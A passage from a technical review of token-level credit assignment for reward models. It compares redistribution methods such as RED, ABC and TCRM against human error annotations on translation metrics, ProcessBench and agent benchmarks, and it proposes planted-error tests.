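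Gradient size had the lowest average AUC and recall for every metric. This gives only a little reason to doubt P2T, which does not use gradient size alone. The result also varied by language pair. On English–Russian, gradient size beat plain attention for UniTE when UniTE had only the source or only the reference.

The metrics' accuracy limits all these figures, because token-level credit that faithfully reflects a score cannot reveal an error that did not affect the score. COMET's correlation with the experts' sentence scores was between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on the language pair and the type of text.

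### How the attention heads were chosen

The large version of XLM-R has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. For both attention methods, Rei and colleagues combined the five best heads, because this had worked better than using the single best head in earlier work. They do not say which data they used to rank the heads. If they used the same error marks that they later tested against, the results for these methods are too favourable.

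Luck would explain little of that advantage. With thousands of annotated sentences, a head with no relation to the errors would have an AUC close to 0.5, and even the best of 384 such heads would be only slightly above that. The bigger concern is that a head's relation to the errors could be real but irrelevant. For example, a head might give high weight to rare words, which translation systems often get wrong. That head would rank high on agreement with human marks even if it barely affected the score.

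Choosing the heads on separate data would make the reported AUC a fair estimate of how well five heads chosen this way find new errors, but it would not make the choice more faithful to the score. It would also give the attention methods an advantage over gradient size and embedding similarity, which have no heads to choose.

ABC has no such selection step and averages all the heads in the reward model's last layer, including any that have nothing to do with errors. The figures for attention therefore probably overstate how well ABC would do in the same test. A developer could improve ABC by choosing heads, but would need a set of responses with marked errors, and the appeal of redistribution is that it doesn't require one.

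### Finding errors without consulting the score

Embedding similarity, the best method for COMET, compares the encoder's representations of individual words and doesn't use the layers that turn the encoded sentences into a score. It would mark the same words if those layers had random weights, so its AUC of 0.679 doesn't show which words affected the score.

Rei and colleagues tested whether training on ratings had taught the encoder to represent errors differently, so that the embeddings reflected the score indirectly. They ran the same method on XLM-R before any training on human ratings, when it had no quality score to explain. Its AUC was 0.664 and its Recall@K was 0.331. Training on about a million ratings added only 0.015 to the AUC and 0.021 to the recall, so more than 90 per cent of the AUC's margin over chance was present before that training.

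XLM-R trained without any ratings located errors better than either attention or gradient size did when applied to COMET. Anyone who chose a credit rule by its agreement with annotators would therefore pick one that contains no information about the reward. Rei and colleagues report that this has already happened in the WMT 2022 shared task on quality estimation, where embedding similarity and attention × gradient were the two winning approaches in the part that asked for explanations of scores.

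The gradient results are better evidence that UniTE's score responds to errors. Combining attention with the gradient raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 in all three versions of UniTE, and by 0.06 for COMET. The gradient depends on the score, so this improvement suggests that the score is somewhat more sensitive to attention on incorrect words. But the improvement is small, and Rei and colleagues did not alter the highlighted words in these translations to see whether the score changed. They cite earlier work for the faithfulness of gradient methods, and acknowledge that they did not examine how COMET's final layers combine the sentence representations.

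An example from Rei and colleagues shows why disagreement with annotators is also hard to interpret. An English news item describes a couple "grabbing a bite to eat". The German translation's only major error is "griffen", a literal word for grabbing. COMET gave the translation 0.68, close to the lowest 5 per cent of its English–German scores, but the explanation highlighted other words. They conclude that the score is faithful to the explanation even though it disagrees with the experts. They may be right, but the explanation could also have missed what lowered the score. Deciding between the two would require changing the highlighted words and scoring the translation again.

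### Asking annotators to explain their own scores

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, asked annotators to rate each translation from 0 to 100 and then highlight all the words needed to justify the rating, and no others. The highlights therefore show which words people had in mind when they gave the score. This is a closer human equivalent of dividing a score among words than MQM annotation, in which translators mark errors and a formula calculates the score afterwards.

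Three or four annotators rated most translations, and a word counted as wrong if a majority marked it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.45 for Estonian–English to 0.67 for Romanian–English on the translated words. Fomicheva and colleagues cite lower values, 0.25 to 0.34, from an earlier study of detailed MQM annotation. Tying the marks to a score may help people agree, although the languages and annotators also differed between the studies.

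In one Romanian example, the translation reads "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal" when it should say that they pursued the retreating Austrians. All three annotators marked "withdrawal", two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked the date. One team's system, which had no word-level training data, gave its highest values to "Austria" and "withdrawal". An editor correcting the sentence also moved the date to the front, and labels derived automatically from that correction counted every word as wrong. The organizers picked this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the system's average accuracy.

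The competition had two tracks. Teams in the constrained track could not use word-level labels, so they had to obtain explanations from models trained only on sentence scores. A developer who has a reward model but no marked errors is in a similar position. Teams in the other track could train on word-level labels. The organizers measured agreement within each sentence and averaged the results, so pooling words across sentences did not inflate the AUC.

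But the competition tested only imperfect translations. Annotators did not have to explain perfect scores, and the organizers left out the translations that received them, about 35 per cent of the German–Chinese set and 10 per cent of the Russian–German one. The results therefore don't show whether a method wrongly highlights words in a flawless translation. Such false alarms matter more in training than in a competition, because the model would be trained on them. Fomicheva and colleagues also say they aimed to measure plausibility, meaning how closely an explanation resembles one a person would give. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as those based on embedding similarity seem to be.

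### Training on the marks themselves

If error marks are available, a developer can train a model to predict them instead of recovering them from a single score. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) did this for translation in *XCOMET*. One output of their model scores the sentence, and another labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. They first trained the model on about a million sentence ratings, then on 176,000 examples in the MQM format, some of them synthetic. In this second stage, the token labels had 98 per cent of the weight in the training objective. A last stage used about 25,000 high-quality examples and moved most of the weight back to the sentence score.

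The larger version reached an average character F1 of 0.280, and the smaller one 0.269. GPT-4, prompted with five examples, got 0.262. These figures can't be compared with UniTE's 0.693, which is an AUC and comes from a different test set. We can't tell from these papers how much accuracy a developer gains by training on errors marked by people. To find out, someone would have to run both kinds of model on the same translations and score them with the same metric.

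Agreement between people is a more useful comparison. Riley and colleagues found a character F1 of 0.31 to 0.35 between translators on their first pass. The larger xCOMET model got 0.320 on English–German and 0.257 on Chinese–English, with a similar scoring rule but on different translations. Its agreement with human marks seems fairly close to a second translator's, at least on English–German. Either direct training doesn't locate errors anywhere near perfectly, or these marks are too inconsistent to show that it does.

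The xCOMET model also offers an alternative to dividing a score: it can build one from the errors it finds. Guerreiro and colleagues subtract 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical one, and rescale the total:

$$\hat{y} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{25}\right)$$

A translation with one major error and two minor ones gets 0.72. This score is calculated from the marked errors, so they show exactly which words lowered it, though the model may have marked the wrong words. Scores built only from the larger model's error spans were moderately less accurate than its full score. Their average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.525, compared with 0.609 for the full score and 0.507 for COMET.

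The same guarantee does not apply to the sentence score that xCOMET predicts directly, which comes from a separate output. For the larger model, that score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the one built from the spans, depending on the input. The two usually move together, but even a model trained to find errors can give a translation a low sentence score for reasons that the marked spans do not show.

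### What "97 per cent reasonable" means

For reward models, the closest thing to a human check is RED's questionnaire. Each of 20 annotators judged 10 items, which contained a prompt, a response and RED's credit for every token. The annotators had to judge whether the rewards "appropriately reflect the significance of the generated responses", and they called 97 per cent of the credit sequences reasonable. Li and colleagues chose this format partly because responses could exceed 1,000 tokens, too many for people to label individually.

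If every annotator answered every item, that is 194 of 200 judgments. The paper doesn't report whether the annotators all saw the same 10 responses, how the researchers chose the responses, or how often annotators agreed with each other about the same response. If there were only 10 responses, the result would be weak evidence about other prompts. If there were 200 different responses, the sampling error would be small, with a range of about 94 to 99 per cent, but the study would still have no control.

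A control matters because people may find many ways of dividing the credit reasonable. The RED paper gives the example "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse." An annotator could easily accept a high credit on "Yes", any part of Disney's name, "original", "creator", or either word of "Mickey Mouse", which together make up 8 of the 12 words. If annotators looked only at the word with the highest credit, a random division would pass about two thirds of the time. They saw all the values, so the real pass rate of random credits could be higher or lower, but the 97 per cent should be compared with that rate, not with zero.

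Li and colleagues could have measured it by shuffling RED's credits among the tokens of the same response, or by showing ABC's credits as well, and asking annotators to choose between unlabelled versions. Elsewhere in the paper, they did ask 20 participants to choose between responses from competing training methods, again with 10 questions each.

Annotators may also judge a reward reasonable when it falls on an error. In the Disney example, RED gives its highest reward to "Yes", the word that decides the answer. But most accounts name the animator Ub Iwerks as Mickey Mouse's co-creator, so an unqualified "Yes" is at least questionable. An annotator who judged only importance would approve the reward, while one who checked the facts might want a penalty there. The questionnaire covers "significance" but doesn't require annotators to find mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how many of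 the responses contained one. The 97 per cent could therefore come mostly from correct responses, which have no errors to locate.

### How far the translation results apply to reward models

The later methods have the same gap. Wu and colleagues write that P2T gives the heaviest penalty to the "culprit" tokens in a wrong step, but their evidence in the main text is accuracy after training, not a comparison of the penalized tokens with marked errors.

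Other methods start from spans marked by language models rather than people. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o quotes the parts of a response that deserve a reward or a penalty, and about 30 per cent of tokens get a nonzero reward. The paper reports that fewer than 2.5 per cent of the quoted spans failed to match the response, which it describes as high fidelity. This shows that GPT-4o copied the words accurately, but it could still have marked correct statements as false. *BALTO* (2026) uses a prompted evaluator that extracts factual claims, verifies them and returns the passages that are wrong. When the method cannot isolate the wrong part of a claim, it marks the whole claim, so it also treats some correct words as errors.

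People provided the detailed labels for Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method from Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues (not the group that developed P2T). Li and colleagues describe the method as giving rewards to short segments of text and depending on laborious human labelling. It is closer to xCOMET than to RED because its detailed rewards come from labels and don't have to be recovered from a single score. Its span labels could also serve as a test set. A researcher could train an ordinary reward model on preferences between whole responses, divide its scores using RED, ABC, SCAR and P2T, and compare the resulting credits with the labelled spans.

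Until someone does this, the translation results give only a rough idea of what to expect. A translation metric can compare each word with a source text, and often with a reference translation too. For UniTE, using the reference alone instead of the source alone raised the best AUC from 0.660 to 0.684. A chatbot's reward model usually has no reference answer, and a prompt such as "Explain how vaccines work" limits the response far less than a source sentence limits its translation. Of the published figures, the source-only 0.660 comes from the setting closest to a reward model's, and it is probably higher than a reward model would reach.

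The same AUC of 0.69 would also be less useful in long responses. In a 1,000-token response with few errors, about 300 correct tokens would outrank a typical wrong one. Chatbot responses also have faults that are not in any single word, such as an argument that does not answer the question.

The models also differ. Translation metrics such as COMET learn to predict ratings, while reward models learn which of two responses people prefer. XLM-R can use the whole sentence to represent each word, but the reward models behind RED process text from left to right. Because of these differences, the low results for gradient size and the better results for attention × gradient may not hold for reward models, so they are a poor basis for choosing between P2T and ABC.

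The control with XLM-R is easier to transfer. Before crediting a reward model with finding errors, a researcher should check how well the underlying language model finds them without preference training. A simple baseline would rank tokens by the probability the language model assigns them, lowest first, since false or garbled words are often unexpected. If RED's credits agreed with human marks no better than this baseline did, there would be little reason to attribute the agreement to the reward.

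Collecting these marks need not be expensive. Fomicheva and colleagues spent about 4,000 euros to have 4,590 translations annotated, most of them by at least three people. Checking the facts in a long answer takes longer than checking a sentence, but a few hundred annotated responses would be enough for a first comparison of the redistribution rules.

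## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

A published comparison between token credit and errors marked by people exists for mathematics, but not for chatbot answers. It uses ProcessBench, the benchmark in which experts located the first error in each solution. Of the four redistribution rules, the comparison includes only ABC, which divides a score among tokens according to attention, although some of the results also matter for RED.

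### What ProcessBench contains

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The models had split their text into paragraphs inconsistently, so a language model first divided each solution into logically complete steps. Annotators then marked the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none.

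One problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step includes the equation cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the annotators marked that step. A step also counts as wrong if it leaves out a necessary condition or justification, so some labelled errors have no wrong token to penalize.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated without reference solutions, so Zheng and colleagues provided them. Three annotators had to agree on the same step. If the first three did not, the team added a fourth and a fifth, and it discarded the solution if three still did not agree. This removed about 30 per cent of solutions. The remaining labels are fairly reliable, but the benchmark probably excludes many of the errors that are hardest to locate. The first three annotators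 agreed on only 47.8 per cent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept.

Many solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. This limits any reward model trained only on final answers, because its training signal doesn't mark these steps as wrong. The table's last column gives the first-error F1, from 0 to 100, of a hypothetical scorer that locates every error that makes the final answer wrong but misses all the others.

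| Part | Solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Flawed solutions with a right answer | F1 of the imaginary scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 3.5% | 3% | 98 |
| MATH | 1,000 | 18.8% | 16% | 91 |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 32.2% | 24% | 86 |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 51.8% | 34% | 79 |

The process reward models of 2024 scored far below these limits. Three learned from labels estimated by completing a solution many times from each step, and their average F1 was between 26.6 and 31.5. Zheng and colleagues trained another on step labels from people, and it scored 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model they only prompted to find the error, scored 87.9 and beat the imaginary scorer on the two hardest parts.

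### Turning token credit into a verdict on a step

To test token credit on ProcessBench, a researcher has to turn hundreds of numbers into a single answer, such as "step 4" or "no error". Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, keeps a running total of the credit and reads it at the end of each step. If step $k$ ends at token $e_k$, the change across the step is

$$D_k = S_{e_k} - S_{e_{k-1}}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i \le t} c_i$$

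The step counts as correct if $D_k$ is above a threshold, and the first step that fails is the predicted error. For a reward model that produces prefix scores, the running total is the prefix score. Two variants first convert the totals to values between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, then take their difference or ratio. For each model, Nikulkov chose the variant and threshold with the best F1 on the GSM8K part, then applied them to the other three parts. Zheng and colleagues had set thresholds the same way. The GSM8K results are therefore a little too favourable, and the published averages include them.

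In its plain form, $D_k$ is the sum of the credits in the step, so it doesn't depend on where in the step they fall. A penalty on a wrong digit counts the same as an equal penalty on the line break that follows, so a rule can do well on ProcessBench and still penalize the wrong tokens in a step.

ABC has a more serious problem here because its credits are proportional to the final score. Suppose a four-step solution has a score of −4, and the steps receive 5, 15, 20 and 60 per cent of the attention. Their credits are −0.2, −0.6, −0.8 and −2.4, so a threshold of −0.7 flags step 3 as the first error. If the score were −8 with the same attention, the credits would double and the same threshold would flag step 2. The predicted location of the error therefore depends on the reward model's score for the whole solution.

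### Nikulkov's comparison

Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, wanted a reward model whose prefix scores mean something. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the usual training on preferences and adds two penalties for each response. With $s_k$ for the prefix score at token $k$ and $s_K$ for the final score, they are

$$0.01 \sum_{k<K} (s_k - s_K)^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{k<K} (s_k - s_{k+1})^2$$

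The first penalty pulls every prefix score towards the final score, and the second pulls it towards the next prefix's score. Training holds the later score in each pair fixed, so only the earlier one moves. The final score is not yet known at a prefix, so the best output is the average final score of responses that begin with that prefix. Nikulkov proves this for each penalty separately, but in his tests the trained models only approximate this average.

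The comparison also includes an implicit process reward model. This method defines the reward of a response through two language models, one in training and one frozen as a reference:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token and needs no separate redistribution rule. Training still uses only labels for complete responses. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench, and an added column excludes the part used to choose the thresholds.

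| System | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, 8B | General preferences | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| ABC, applied to the mathematics TCRM | Final answers | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Implicit model, 8B, no reference | Final answers | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 37.8 |
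| Implicit model, 8B | Final answers | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| TCRM, 8B, trained on mathematics | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Steps | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Steps | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 75.3 |

(The first average is as published; the four parts give 23.5.)

The most direct comparison is between ABC and the mathematics TCRM, because they use the same network. TCRM, which reads the network's prefix scores, gets 44.9, and ABC, which reads its attention, gets 24.7. But Nikulkov trained this network to have good prefix scores and did nothing to improve its attention. He did not run ABC on an ordinary reward model, where it might do better or worse.

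On the two hardest parts, ABC's F1 scores of 16.0 and 15.1 are about what a scorer could get without reading the solutions, because errors cluster in the early steps. If 15 per cent of the errors in a part are at step 3, a scorer that answers "step 3" 72 per cent of the time and "no error" otherwise would get an F1 of about 16. The 15 per cent figure is assumed, but plausible for solutions with eight or nine steps. ABC does clearly better than such guessing on GSM8K, though its threshold was fitted there.

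Training data matters about as much as the credit rule. The TCRM trained on general preferences averages 21 points lower than the one trained on mathematics, and slightly lower than ABC. Most reward models in RLHF learn from general preferences, so a developer should not expect a chatbot's reward model to reach 44.9 on mathematics.

TCRM's lead over the implicit models depends on GSM8K. TCRM is ahead by 1.7 points on the full average, but without GSM8K the implicit model with no reference is ahead by 0.9 points.

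The 78.3 comes from a system trained on labels for individual steps, not from a credit rule. That system is also nine times larger than the 8B models and builds on a different base model, a Qwen mathematics model. Size explains little of its lead, since the 7B version scores 73.5. The table can't show how much of the lead comes from the step labels and how much from the base model.

### Ordinary reward models halfway through a response

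RED builds its credits from the prefix scores of a reward model that was never trained to score prefixes. Nikulkov tested such scores, though not RED itself. He trained ordinary reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs and recorded how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score on held-out pairs, both at the last token and halfway through each response. The table also gives the typical change in score from one token to the next, calculated as the square root of his reported mean squared change.

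| Base model | Accuracy at the end, ordinary | Accuracy halfway, ordinary | Accuracy halfway, TCRM | Change per token, ordinary | Change per token, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
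| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Some pairs may not differ until the second half, so perfect accuracy may be impossible. But TCRM's results show that the first halves often contain enough information to choose, and the ordinary models mostly failed to use it. On three other preference datasets, ordinary Llama models were also close to chance halfway through, with accuracies between 48.9 and 53.8 per cent.

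The last two columns apply directly to RED, because RED's credit for a token is the change in score at that token. In the ordinary Llama model, a typical credit is about 3 points in either direction. A gap of 3 points between two complete responses would mean a 95 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Most words in a response can't matter that much, so a large part of these credits must be noise.

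This is strong evidence against trusting RED's individual token credits on models like these, but it does not show that the credits are useless. The halfway point often falls in the middle of a sentence, where the prefix score may be least accurate. Scores at the ends of sentences or steps could be better, and the sum of RED's credits over a step depends only on the scores at its two ends. The accuracy test also compares two different responses, while RED compares neighbouring points in the same response. A simple experiment that is still missing is to run the ProcessBench procedure on one of the ordinary reward models and compare the result with TCRM's.

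TCRM comes close to that experiment for a better reward model. Nikulkov defines a token's contribution by the same subtraction as RED, so the 44.9 is roughly what RED's rule achieves once the prefix scores have been trained. Li and colleagues presented RED as requiring no extra training, but these results suggest that the extra training may be necessary.

### When a good forecast misses the mistake

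Even a perfect prefix score of this kind would not detect errors perfectly, because it estimates how the response will end. Nikulkov warns that this is different from the quality of what the model has written so far.

The score can fall before the model makes a mistake. Suppose a solution has an 80 per cent chance of ending correctly. In step 2, the model chooses a valid but laborious method that often leads it to make errors, and the chance drops to 40 per cent. In step 3 it makes an error, and the chance drops to 10 per cent. Step 2 gets the largest penalty although it contains no error, so ProcessBench would count a prediction of step 2 as wrong.

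The largest drop in the predicted chance of success can also come after the error. If the model usually checks its work and catches slips, the prediction might fall only from 80 to 70 per cent at the error itself, then much further a step later, when the model moves on without checking. If a solution already looks hopeless, the eventual mistake can hardly lower the prediction, because 5 per cent can fall by at most 5 points.

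Some examples from Nikulkov's own models show related effects, with the score falling in responses that contain no error. Asked for the capital of Italy, the response "It is Rome" loses score on its opening words, because the reward model scores direct answers higher, and regains it on "Rome". Adding "also known as The Eternal City" to a correct answer also lowers the score at first, and the score recovers only partly once the phrase turns out to be true. The end-of-text token often causes a large jump too, because until then the response could still add something right or wrong. In an algebra example with a mistake in step 3, the score did fall sharply on the wrong tokens, as it did in his example of a wrong Fibonacci number, but he chose these cases as illustrations.

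PPO requires an estimate of the expected score at each token. When Nikulkov used TCRM's forecasts as that estimate, peak memory use fell by 27 per cent and the resulting language model was about as good as one trained the usual way. A judge model preferred the model trained with TCRM in 33.7 per cent of comparisons and the other in 34.3 per cent. The forecasts were only a baseline, and the reward still came from the final score, so the result does not show whether differences between the forecasts would make good token rewards.

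### Learning which step failed from the final answer

The same confusion affects process reward models that learn from sampled completions. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that labels derived from these completions reflect what happens after a step rather than whether the step is correct. Their method, LCA (learnable credit assignment), still uses only final answers but assumes instead that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

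The model reads each prefix of the solution, up to the end of step $t$, and outputs a probability $p_t$ that it already contains an error. LCA combines these into one probability for the whole solution and trains it to match the final answer:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Jia and colleagues tried taking the largest $p_t$ instead, which expresses the assumption exactly, but the model soon gave useful outputs only at the last step. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can get the final answer's label right without judging the earlier prefixes.

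Suppose a four-step solution has an error in step 3. A model that flags the error immediately outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, and one that flags it only at the end outputs 0, 0, 0, 1. The maximum is 1 for both. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighted sum is 0.73 for the first and 0.48 for the second, so training rewards early detection. Flagging all four steps would be rewarded even more, with a sum of 1. Correct solutions discourage this, because they contain similar correct steps and flagging those raises the loss.

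Jia and colleagues prove that the true labels optimize their objective, but only if $\alpha$ is small enough and correct prefixes appear often enough in correct solutions. Their main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, where no step can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. The sum is therefore closer to an average than to a maximum, and it is unclear whether the proof applies.

LCA got an average F1 of 37.6 with a 3B Llama model, compared with 30.9 for the next best method trained on the same data. With a 7B Qwen model, the scores were 40.2 and 38.1. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the 7B model on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The runner-up for the 7B model also beat LCA on the two hardest parts. The gain therefore looks solid for the 3B model but uncertain for the 7B model.

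These averages can't be compared with Nikulkov's because the training data and base models were different. The implicit process reward model scored 32.5 in Jia and colleagues' 7B experiments and 43.2 in Nikulkov's, a larger difference than most of those between methods in either paper.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the labels. Jia and colleagues took solutions in which people had marked every step and trained LCA only on whether each solution contained a wrong step. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it came close to a model trained on all the step labels. This label is better than one based on the final answer because it also marks as wrong the solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. LCA trained on final answers still trails models trained on human step labels, as its developers acknowledge. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*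 (2026) similarly concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, and reports a very low F1 for a model trained on automatically estimated step labels.

### Scores for every token

A step can be dozens of words long, so finding the wrong step doesn't identify which of its tokens are wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, TokenHD, that estimates the probability that each token in a solution is part of an error. Four language models marked the errors in its training data, and two stronger ones, GPT-5 and o3, marked the test data.

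On four mathematics benchmarks, the 8B version had a token F1 of 64 to 69 on solutions with errors and left 96 to 99 per cent of tokens unflagged in error-free solutions. The smallest version, with 0.6B parameters, had an F1 of 61 to 65, so a model trained on token labels does not seem to need to be large to locate errors of this kind.

Min and colleagues also turned the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the best system in Nikulkov's table, into token scores by giving every token the score of its step. TokenHD beat the 72B version by 30 to 57 points on all five benchmarks. Most of that gap may come from the conversion. If a 60-token step contains a 5-token error, even a perfect step scorer flags all 60 tokens and gets an F1 of 0.15. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM may therefore have found the right step nearly every time despite its lower scores.

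P2T penalizes every token in a penalized step, so the same arithmetic applies to it at a threshold of zero. It could do better only if its top-ups rank the erroneous tokens first, and Min and colleagues' test could show whether they do.

TokenHD's figures depend on the models that marked the errors. Human raters gave the marks 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, but they were judging existing marks with help from another language model. Riley and colleagues' translators often accepted false marks in that situation. The test also leaves out solutions with a wrong answer in which GPT-5 and o3 found no error, and those are probably among the hardest. TokenHD learned from marks made with the same instructions as the test marks, which gives it an advantage over any system that did not.

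The detector's accuracy can also depend on which model writes the solutions. Its training solutions came only from GPT-4o-mini, but Min and colleagues found that it still worked well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though not on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the MATH-500 benchmark, its F1 was 41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions and 65 for GPT-4o-mini's. This matters for reinforcement learning because the model that writes the responses changes throughout training.

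### Agents that use tools

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to agents that search the web, run commands or handle customer requests. It has 1,000 runs, in which people labelled 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a link that turns out to be dead. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767). They could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised their agreement, although the final labels matched each model's only 67 to 72 per cent of the time.

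Fan and colleagues prompted 20 language models to label the steps. The best results were 81.6 per cent of steps labelled correctly and 65.8 per cent of first errors identified. The first-error figure is more informative, because labelling every step as helpful would already be right about 60 per cent of the time, judging from the benchmark's published counts. The models gave too many positive labels and had trouble telling neutral steps from harmful ones. None of them used token credit, so the results indicate how hard the task is for a model that can reason about each step, but not how well a redistribution rule would do.

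Unlike ProcessBench, the benchmark also counts every later step that depends on a mistake as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight in step 3 and then arranges a hotel and a taxi for the wrong day. All three steps get −1. If the reward model's prefix score falls at the booking and then stays low, RED penalizes only step 3 and appears to miss two errors. The prefix score itself is low at all three steps, which matches the labels. Researchers who test RED on this benchmark should therefore compare the labels with the running total of RED's credits, and use the change across each step only to find the first error.

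## Planted errors and counterfactual edits

When a credit rule misses an error that people have marked, either the rule put the penalty in the wrong place or the reward model never lowered its score for that error. The marks alone don't show which happened. A researcher can find out by adding an error to a correct response, or removing a real one, and scoring the text again.

### How to plant an error

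The planted-error test has four steps:

1. Take a response that people have checked and found correct.
2. Change one fact, number or negation and leave everything else alone.
3. Score both versions and confirm that the score fell.
4. Divide the changed version's score among its tokens, and see whether the penalty falls on the change.

Step 3 tests the reward model and step 4 tests the credit rule. If the score did not fall, the reward model did not detect the error, and a faithful rule has no drop in score to assign to it. Suppose system A's reward model lowers its score for 90 per cent of planted errors, and its credit rule locates 60 per cent of those. System B's reward model lowers its score for 60 per cent, and its rule locates 90 per cent of those. Both systems locate 54 per cent of the planted errors, but A needs a better rule and B needs a better reward model. Researchers should therefore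 report how often the score fell, and measure localization only on the responses where it did.

The responses whose score did not fall are useful as a control. If a rule finds the planted errors in them just as often as in responses whose score fell, it is finding the errors without using the score, as embedding similarity did in translation.

Almost any edit changes the score a little, so the fall in step 3 needs a comparison, such as the change from a harmless edit of the same size (replacing "began" with "started", for example). A reward model may also score one word above another regardless of the facts. If it scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" when the prompt asks for Australia's capital, the researcher should also test a prompt that asks for the largest city, where "Sydney" is right and "Canberra" is the planted error. The wrong answer should lower the score in both cases.

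Comparing the credits in the two versions is more informative than looking at the changed version alone. Let $y$ be the correct response, $y'$ the changed one and $E$ the set of changed tokens. If the edit keeps the number of tokens the same and the credits sum to the score, the share of the fall that lands on the change is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} (c_i - c'_i)}{R(x,y) - R(x,y')}$$

This share is easy to calculate for RED, because a left-to-right model gives both versions the same prefix scores until the change. Suppose the correct response has a final score of 2.0 and the changed one −1.0, and the prefix scores just after the changed token are 1.5 and −0.3. The changed token accounts for 1.8 of the 3.0-point difference, or 60 per cent, and later tokens account for the rest.

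ABC has a particular problem with this test because all its credits take the sign of the final score. A good response with one planted error may still have a positive score. If the reward model attended most to the error, the error ranks as the least suspicious token in the response. If the developer subtracts a constant from every score and makes the total negative, the same token ranks as the most suspicious. This sign change would turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1, or the reverse. Preference training doesn't determine which version is right, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores.

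Adding a constant $b$ to every score doesn't change RED's credits. In SCAR, it adds $b/N$ to the credit of each of the $N$ segments, because the value of an empty response stays fixed at zero while the other scores rise. This doesn't change how the segments rank by credit, but some credits may change sign.

### Corrupted translations

Rei and colleagues ran a version of this test on COMET and UniTE, the translation metrics they had also compared with human error marks. They used the program SMAUG to plant errors in correct Chinese-to-English translations.

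| Planted error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 978 | A peace initiative "proposed by Vietnam" becomes one "proposed by Russia" |
| Negation | 669 | A decision that will "greatly affect" Spanish tourism will now "greatly benefit" it |
| Hallucination | 530 | "Because of the epidemic" becomes "Because we have a lot of friends around during the epidemic" |
| Number | 432 | An exhibition "open until July 29" is now "open until July 2018" |

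(The paper gives the total as 2,610, but its counts add up to 2,609.)

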